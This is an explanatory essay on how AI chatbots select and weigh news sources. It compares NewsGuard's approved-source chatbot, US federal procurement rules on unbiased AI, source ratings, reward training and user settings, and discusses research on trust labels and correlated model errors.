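General rules leave most of the choice of sources to the chatbot. Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

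The 90% combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots chose poor sources. If every failure on accuracy involved a factual error, about 54% of the answers failed only on bias or sources. Those failures depend heavily on the grader's standards. One grader might pass an answer about voter fraud that cites only outlets with high expert ratings, while another might fail it for leaving out conservative outlets. The 36% is easier to interpret, although graders can disagree about facts too.

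NewsGuard AI, a chatbot launched in June 2026, takes most of the choice of sources away from the model. It answers only from sites that NewsGuard's staff rate as generally reliable. NewsGuard (2026) says 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated meet this standard. They include opinion sites across the political spectrum, newsletters, and the websites of local governments, hospitals and universities. NewsGuard also gave the chatbot 41 editorial safeguards, such as citing a source for every fact, and access to a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims that its journalists have debunked.

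The list works as a source prior with only two values, in or out, so some of the dispute over NewsGuard's scores is irrelevant here. China Daily scores higher than Newsmax, but both are far below the range NewsGuard calls generally credible, so the chatbot should use neither. Critics would do better to look at outlets close to the cutoff, where one pass-or-fail decision can determine whether the chatbot ever cites a site.

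An outlet that NewsGuard has never rated is excluded, just like one that failed. NewsGuard operates in nine countries, so the chatbot probably has few local sources for a question about Bangladesh. A list also doesn't settle disagreements between approved sites. If two sites report different casualty numbers, the chatbot can give both, as its safeguards on even-handed reporting suggest, or the underlying model has to choose one.

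A list of approved sites is a strong defence against planted stories. The Pravda network could publish millions more articles, and none would reach a chatbot that uses only those sites unless an approved outlet repeated one. Blocking known propaganda sites is less secure, because a campaign can register new addresses faster than raters can find them.

NewsGuard says the leading chatbots spread false claims on controversial topics 35% of the time. The figure comes from its own audits, at least one of which included deliberately malicious prompts. Asking NewsGuard AI the same questions wouldn't be an entirely fair comparison, because the audits use claims NewsGuard has investigated and NewsGuard AI can look up the debunkings. A set of false claims chosen by somebody else would be more informative.

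The chatbot also gives NewsGuard a new commercial relationship with the outlets it rates. NewsGuard shares revenue equally with the publishers the chatbot cites, and some of them will promote the chatbot to their readers in return for half the subscription fees they bring in. A publisher therefore has a financial reason to want a good rating, and NewsGuard has a reason to want popular publishers on its list. Goldman's layperson should take this kind of interest into account.

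### Rules for models the US government buys

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and does not regulate what companies offer to the public. That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out how agencies should carry out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending.

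The order has two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

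The first principle partly concerns knowledge conflicts. A model should express uncertainty when reliable sources disagree, but not every time an unreliable source contradicts a reliable one. The vendor must therefore decide which sources are reliable, and the memo doesn't explain how. Many models would also have to behave differently to comply, since most of those Schuster and colleagues tested rarely declined to choose between conflicting claims.

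Under the exception in the second principle, a vendor that let users see which outlets its model favoured could argue that any judgement in its source list was readily accessible to them. That argument would be weaker if the vendor had trained the same preferences into the model without disclosing them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They don't have to ask which sources a model favours. If an agency wants more assurance, it can also request the system prompt, details of training that affected how factual the answers are, or a feature that makes the model cite its sources. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

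The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closer to addressing how sources are selected. A contractor must warrant that it used reasonable processes to promote factual answers, "including use of curated data sources". It must also give notice of any changes to the training data that it knows about, can disclose, and considers likely to affect factuality or neutrality. The clause doesn't name any sources or specify who should curate them.

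The same clause forbids a model from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. The two requirements could conflict. If a contractor selected news sites by expert ratings, and right-leaning sites were rated lower on average, the data would contain fewer of them. The contractor could defend this as the curation the clause calls for, while a critic could say it favours one viewpoint.

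The department wants contractors, where feasible, to use "prompt-pair" tests, which compare a model's answers to matching questions about each side. A tester might ask for the best arguments for the Democrats' tax plan and then for the Republicans'. These tests might not reveal a bias in which sources a model uses, because it could write two equally sympathetic answers while taking all its facts from newspapers on one side. To detect that, a test would have to record the citations as well, or swap outlets' names on the same material.

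The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, wrote three versions of its own clause in 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the third.

| Version | The contractor's duty | Wording on ideology |
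|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the system follows both principles | Bans favouring ideological dogmas and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example |
| June draft | Ensure that the system follows them | Drops the example and lists ways in which a contractor might introduce bias |
| October clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity | Drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements |

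The June draft would have applied most directly to source priors. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026) quotes its list of methods, which included "training data selection" and the references that a model retrieves. If a contractor had kept Newsmax out of a model's search results because of its NewsGuard score, the GSA could have asked whether that was a partisan judgement. The contractor would have replied that it was a judgement about accuracy, which would have repeated the argument over NewsGuard. The draft covered only intentional bias, so a preference that a model had picked up from web text without anyone's knowledge would probably not have violated it.

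The GSA removed this language after receiving more than 75 public comments. The October clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's regulations that works as policy until the GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), so the wording could change again. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is an important feature, but not when a contractor only uses one internally.

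The softer wording still leaves the government a lot of discretion. The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes a model's answers substantially more biased or less truthful. A contractor that doesn't know what the tests measure might decide it is safest to remove any visible preference between outlets, including a preference for the more accurate ones.

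Grok would be an obvious test of how the government applies these rules. A coalition of civil society groups warned OMB that buying or using it would violate the executive order, and a member of one of those groups wrote in Lawfare that the administration seems to accept certain biases. The coalition cited Grok's answers, such as conspiratorial claims about South Africa. The instruction to assume that opinions in the media are biased could also violate the order, as an ideological judgement that xAI deliberately built in, but xAI could reply that anyone can read its prompts on GitHub. OMB would then have to decide whether a file on a site for programmers is "readily accessible" to an official using the chatbot.

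## Should developers set these judgments or leave them to emerge?

The US government's purchasing rules require truthful models but don't specify which sources a model should trust, so developers still have to choose. They could keep whatever source preferences training produces, adopt ratings from an outside organisation, train models to assess sources without a list, or let users decide.

The choice matters most when a search returns a source that few people have written about. Suppose a national newspaper reports that a town council has voted to close the swimming pool, but a local news site with one reporter says the council only agreed to consult residents about closing it. Several other outlets have repeated the newspaper's story, and the council won't publish its minutes for another month. A resident asks a chatbot whether the pool is closing.

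### Leaving source priors to emerge

Pretraining draws on what millions of people have written about sources, and on how often those sources agree with other text. No rating organisation could consult so many people. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues describe large models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. If source priors work like this, they pool many judgments, and no company has to become the official rater of the press.

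The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved power away from experts and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes this passage with approval. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's argument that language models bring people's views of reality closer together. Williams is describing the effects of language models, not proposing a policy for developers. But if he is right, models already favour expert opinion without anyone giving them a list of trusted sources.

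*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) provides some support. The study compared 15 models with leading economists, who had given 45,983 responses to 885 propositions. The models mostly agreed with the economists' consensus, but matched the majority less often where the economists were divided. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because a few different responses can reverse a narrow majority. The study also measured agreement with opinions about economics, which a model could match without knowing which sources to trust.

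A developer that leaves source priors alone still accepts the side effects of decisions it made for other reasons. Developers filter the web before training, and some pay for particular publishers' work. By 2024 OpenAI had contracts with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and *The Atlantic*, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Unfiltered web data isn't neutral either. The *Washington Post* found the Russian state outlet RT in training sets, along with several outlets that NewsGuard rates poorly, according to *The Battle Over Using Journalism to Build AI Models is Just Starting* in Nieman Reports.

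A defender could reply that a filter for educational pages isn't aimed at any outlet, whereas a list gives a company, or a government pressuring it, a direct way to demote a particular outlet. That is an advantage, but an outlet that a model distrusts has no published reason to dispute and nobody to appeal to.

In the swimming pool case, models would probably trust the newspaper over the local reporter. They tend to favour newspapers with larger circulations, and they favour repeated claims even when the repetition adds no evidence. They would discount the reporter because few people have written about the site, not because the reporter had made a mistake. Philosophers call it epistemic injustice when people's credibility is systematically downgraded, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes resistance to it a condition for trusting an AI system.

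### Adopting outside ratings

In NewsGuard's announcement of its service for AI companies, co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz argues that training on the company's ratings would help AI avoid "misinformation-in, misinformation-out". NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this, but there are good arguments for it. A published rating comes with criteria and reasons, and an outlet can contest it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that NewsGuard's founders sometimes spent hours on the phone with publishers, arguing over the details of a corrections policy.

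Credibility ratings also help with sites that models have little information about, such as the Lyme disease charity that several models misidentified as an animal rights group. Yang and Menczer suggest adding them to pretraining or fine-tuning, or supplying them alongside search results. They mention Google's AI search summaries, which recommended eating rocks in 2024. Google blamed low-quality sources, which a rating might have flagged.

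However, human raters can't cover everything. NewsGuard (2022) reported that its ratings, which numbered fewer than 8,000, covered the sources that accounted for 95% of people's engagement with online news. It has rated many more since, but the sites it hasn't rated are the ones that readers and models know least about. Yang and Menczer call expert rating "neither sustainable nor scalable" for this reason.

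A developer who adopts a list of source ratings also has to defend the disputed ones. For example, if a model trusts China Daily more than Newsmax because NewsGuard does, the developer has to justify that. *Brand-as-Memory* uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings but describes them as "contested and Anglophone-centric", and treats them as one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet. Ratings can also become outdated. A new owner can ruin a good newspaper in months, but a model that learned last year's rating keeps it until the developer retrains the model.

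Developers could deal with outdated ratings by keeping them in the search software, where a correction takes effect at once. They could also show ratings from several organisations without resolving the disagreements. This addresses disputes over the ratings less well, because organisations with similar ideas about journalism can share a slant. Supporters of ratings can fairly respond that models favour some outlets anyway, and that a list at least lets critics see the preference.

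For the pool, much depends on whether anyone has rated the local site. NewsGuard's chatbot uses approved local start-ups, and NewsGuard advertises that the chatbot can provide news from "last night's town board". If the site is on the approved list, the resident could see both accounts. But an outlet's overall score doesn't show who attended the meeting, so the resident can't tell from the list which account is right. If nobody has rated the site, the chatbot will leave it out, though another developer could show such sites and label them as unrated.

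### Teaching methods without a list

A developer could reward a model for checking a source's record, looking at its evidence and working out whether several reports have a single origin, rather than rate outlets in advance. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research make a similar proposal in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They want developers to reward AI agents for judging how trustworthy other agents are and for checking each step by which information reached them. They also want an agent to be able to state how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion.

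Researchers at Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University have begun to build such rewards. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can have a citation for every claim and still count copies as independent sources or ignore a conflict between sources. Its method uses a six-level decision tree to judge a model's whole search, then trains reward models to make the same judgments. Ordinary searches seldom produce the harder conflicts, so the researchers added examples that contain them.

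A model that applied such methods to the pool might compare both outlets' earlier reports on the council with the published minutes. Suppose all 20 of the local site's reports matched, as did six of the newspaper's eight. A simple estimate of the chance that a source's next report is right, due to the mathematician Laplace, is

(number right + 1) ÷ (total + 2)

This gives about 95% for the local site and 70% for the newspaper. If the two accounts were equally plausible beforehand, exactly one is right and the outlets' errors are independent, the odds in favour of the local site are

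(21/22 × 0.3) ÷ (1/22 × 0.7) = 9

or 90%. The other outlets don't change this, because they only repeated the newspaper's story. With general ratings, the newspaper might easily have come out ahead. Ashkinaze and colleagues recognise the same limitation in their own benchmark, noting that Drugs.com deserves more trust about medicines than about films, but that nobody has ratings by subject for large numbers of sites.

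However, rewards require answers that the developer already trusts. If a developer marks a model's conclusions against Reuters or Wikipedia, the model learns to favour sources that agree with them, and the developer has in effect set a list of trusted sources without publishing it. The best reply is that later evidence settles many questions. The council will publish its minutes, and Goldman's astronomer will eventually be proved right or wrong about an eclipse. Developers could train models on thousands of past disputes about votes, election results and company accounts, marking the answers against official records without rating news outlets.

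That reply works only for claims that a trustworthy record later confirms or refutes. A council could falsify its minutes, and no record settles why a councillor changed sides. A model might learn good habits on checkable questions and fail to apply them elsewhere.

The method may also work worst on the topics where people most need it. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, models that started with a wrong answer were more likely to update in the right direction on datasets where they already answered well (a correlation of 0.58 across 65 model-dataset pairs). Models have little information about small towns, so they may judge new evidence about those towns poorly. A fake local site could also claim that its reporter attended the meeting, and models tend to accept such claims without verification.

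### Letting users choose

Khan and colleagues suggest that users should be able to adjust or override a model's source preferences, since people differ in whom they trust. A Catholic reader might want the Vatican's newspaper for church news, and a trader might want only official filings. A less demanding option is to show a rating beside each citation and let the reader decide how much it matters.

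Users can steer a model's choice of sources by telling it what to look for. In an experiment with Amazon sellers, Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price, and it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Telling it to focus on delivery raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. But telling models to ignore their preferences between news outlets made little difference, so a setting such as "prefer local reporting" may work better than "don't be biased".

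The danger is that people will choose sources that confirm what they already believe. Yang and Menczer reversed the political lean of models' ratings by giving the models a party identity, and warn that models adapted to a user's views could deepen political divisions. Marchal and colleagues worry that a personalised agent could trap its user in an "epistemic silo" even if the user never asked for one.

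Marchal and colleagues propose a minimum standard for everyone, such as refusing to produce content that incites violence or clearly endangers public health. Above that minimum, the agent would provide context by default and leave the user in control. This limits the harm, but someone still has to set the minimum. The context may not help much either. In research they cite, people ignored complicated explanations or trusted a system more just because it offered an explanation.

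A resident who prefers local news would get the right answer about the pool if the reporter is careful, but the wrong one if the reporter is a crank with a grudge against the council. Someone who distrusts local amateurs would get the wrong answer when the reporter is careful. It would be better to let users decide which report comes first, but always show them that the reports conflict and that the minutes aren't out yet.

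### Where a developer can intervene

Each of these positions can take effect at several points between collecting the training text and answering a question.

| Point of intervention | What it can change | Who can inspect it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | How much text from each outlet a model learns from | Anyone, if the developer publishes the data | A filter can keep polished falsehoods and lose small, honest sites |
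| Source labels in pretraining | Whether a model learns more from some sites than others | Anyone, if the developer publishes the labels, though their effect on the weights is hard to see | A model may learn a site's subject or style, not its reliability, and old labels persist until retraining |
| Fine-tuning | How a model responds to names, records and evidence | The developer, while outsiders can only test behaviour | A model may learn a shortcut, or start rejecting good corrections |
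| Labels at answer time | How a model treats each document it retrieves | Users, if the chatbot displays them | A wrong, old or forged label can change the answer |
| Prompts | A model's instructions, with immediate effect | Anyone, if the developer publishes them | A model may ignore an instruction or apply it too broadly |

Labelling sources in pretraining is the least tested of these approaches. Adding web addresses to the text can make training more efficient, but nobody has shown that it teaches a model which sites to believe. Labelling false documents as false did little to stop models absorbing their more plausible claims, which is a reason to doubt that a reliability score at the top of a page would work much better.

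Trust labels shown at answer time are easier to study because researchers can change them without retraining the model. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims to check, with evidence from named sites labelled as high, medium, low or unknown trust. Each model gave a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels but kept the evidence and site names the same. They think the swap should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search, but not its verdict.

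The models' confidence and searching responded as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons, but swapping the labels also changed their verdicts. On 984 real-world claims, the swap changed 7.6% of the confident verdicts of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and 10.5% of those of a model twice the size. In one case, a model judged that figures from ice.gov supported a claim about the deportation of gang members. When the site had a low label, the model answered that there was not enough information.

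Most of the changes were of this kind, and they are easy to defend, because withholding judgment is reasonable when all the evidence comes from an unreliable source. Switches between "supported" and "refuted" made up 13% to 40% of the changes and are harder to justify. Su and colleagues argue that no weighing of sources by reliability could explain such a switch when all the high labels are lowered together. That goes slightly too far, because the evidence could also include sources with medium labels, which would then rank above the downgraded ones.

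Fine-tuning made the larger model more dependent on labels. Su and colleagues rewarded it for correct verdicts, proper formatting and citing evidence, and the share of verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. The reward did not include labels, but every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so a model could have learned to use the label as a shortcut. The whole increase came from switches to or from "not enough information", and outright reversals became rarer. Training on each claim twice, with the labels swapped the second time, reduced that share from 8.9% to 7.8% in the smaller model but had no detectable effect in the larger one.

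Giving a source a low accuracy label may not even move a model's answers in the right direction. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions after telling them which option a predictor had picked and how accurate that predictor was. Both models moved towards the predictor's option even when its stated accuracy was 0%. They should have ruled that option out, since a predictor that is always wrong must have picked a wrong answer. The models also moved further towards the option when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

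Prompts are the easiest way to intervene. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend instructing deployed systems to judge a source's reliability before they update, which helped only a little in their tests. Su and colleagues put their rule about verdicts in the prompt, and changes of verdict became more common in 14 of 15 tests. But the same prompt also included advice to search again instead of committing when all the evidence had low trust, so the result doesn't show that stating the rule alone would fail. Some developers may already use prompts to rank sources. Yang and Menczer mention leaked system prompts, which the companies haven't confirmed, that appear to include instructions to consider sources' credibility when searching.

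### When many models make the same mistake

A resident who doubts one chatbot's answer about the pool might ask another, but this won't help if both use the same rating of the local site. Suppose five chatbots each have a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing the site. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. If they all use the same rating, all five will be wrong one time in ten.

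A shared rating might be more accurate than the chatbots' separate judgments, with an error rate of, say, 5%. Users would then get fewer wrong answers overall, but all five chatbots would be wrong together one time in 20. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than less accurate independent judgments would.

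Even without a shared list, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

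The 33% baseline makes this look somewhat worse than it is. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what independence would look like, and on which models and questions a researcher includes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong answer accounts for 70% of errors and the other two account for 15% each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 53.5% of the time. But uneven errors can't easily explain a figure of 99.87%.

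Running several copies of one model adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents that use the same model. The effective number of independent forecasters among n agents with correlation r is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

so ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Together they got 67.6% of questions right, and one agent alone got 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

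For a small outlet, the worst outcome is that every chatbot ignores it. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview at all. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the models ranked too low had little chance of an interview at another firm.

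Leaving source priors to emerge doesn't avoid this problem, since the nine models in Yang and Menczer's audit agreed with one another much more than with experts. If all developers adopted the same list, models could agree even more, but the list's mistakes would be public, and one correction could fix every chatbot that uses it. An error that several models learned in training may go unnoticed, and each developer would have to correct it separately. Models that share a method could reach different conclusions if their searches return different evidence, but they would also share the method's blind spots. User settings would add variety, but people with similar politics would tend to make similar mistakes.

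Developers may be able to keep some variety without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also describes research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. If the same is true of judging news sites, two chatbots could be right equally often and still disagree about the swimming pool.

### Disagreements about facts and about authority

Experiments could settle part of this argument. Researchers could collect thousands of past cases in which local and national outlets contradicted each other, give them to models that use a list of sources and models trained in methods for judging sources, and check the answers against official records. They could also test whether people who choose their own sources form less accurate beliefs than people who accept a chatbot's default.

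No experiment could settle who should have the authority to decide. About a century ago, the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed expert "intelligence bureaus" that would assemble facts for citizens and policymakers. Williams thinks commercial chatbots are now putting that idea into practice, according to Hvylya. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute expresses scepticism that reasoning, or some way of combining people's beliefs, could replace the conflicts of politics. Someone who shares that scepticism could accept a company's ratings as accurate and still object to the company setting them for everyone.

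Marchal and colleagues suggest that rules for AI systems might get their legitimacy from public participation rather than from developers' directives. They would give communities a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge, and let the public decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. The town's residents might then help decide whether chatbots use the local site. That could make the decision more legitimate, but it might not make it more accurate, because residents might vote against a reporter who had embarrassed them.

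Other disagreements involve both facts and authority. Suppose a developer is considering excluding all unrated local sites, of which 950 in every 1,000 are honest and 50 are fake. Researchers could establish those numbers by checking a sample, but that wouldn't settle whether excluding 50 fakes is worth losing 950 honest sites, or whether the developer should make that decision for the towns the sites cover.
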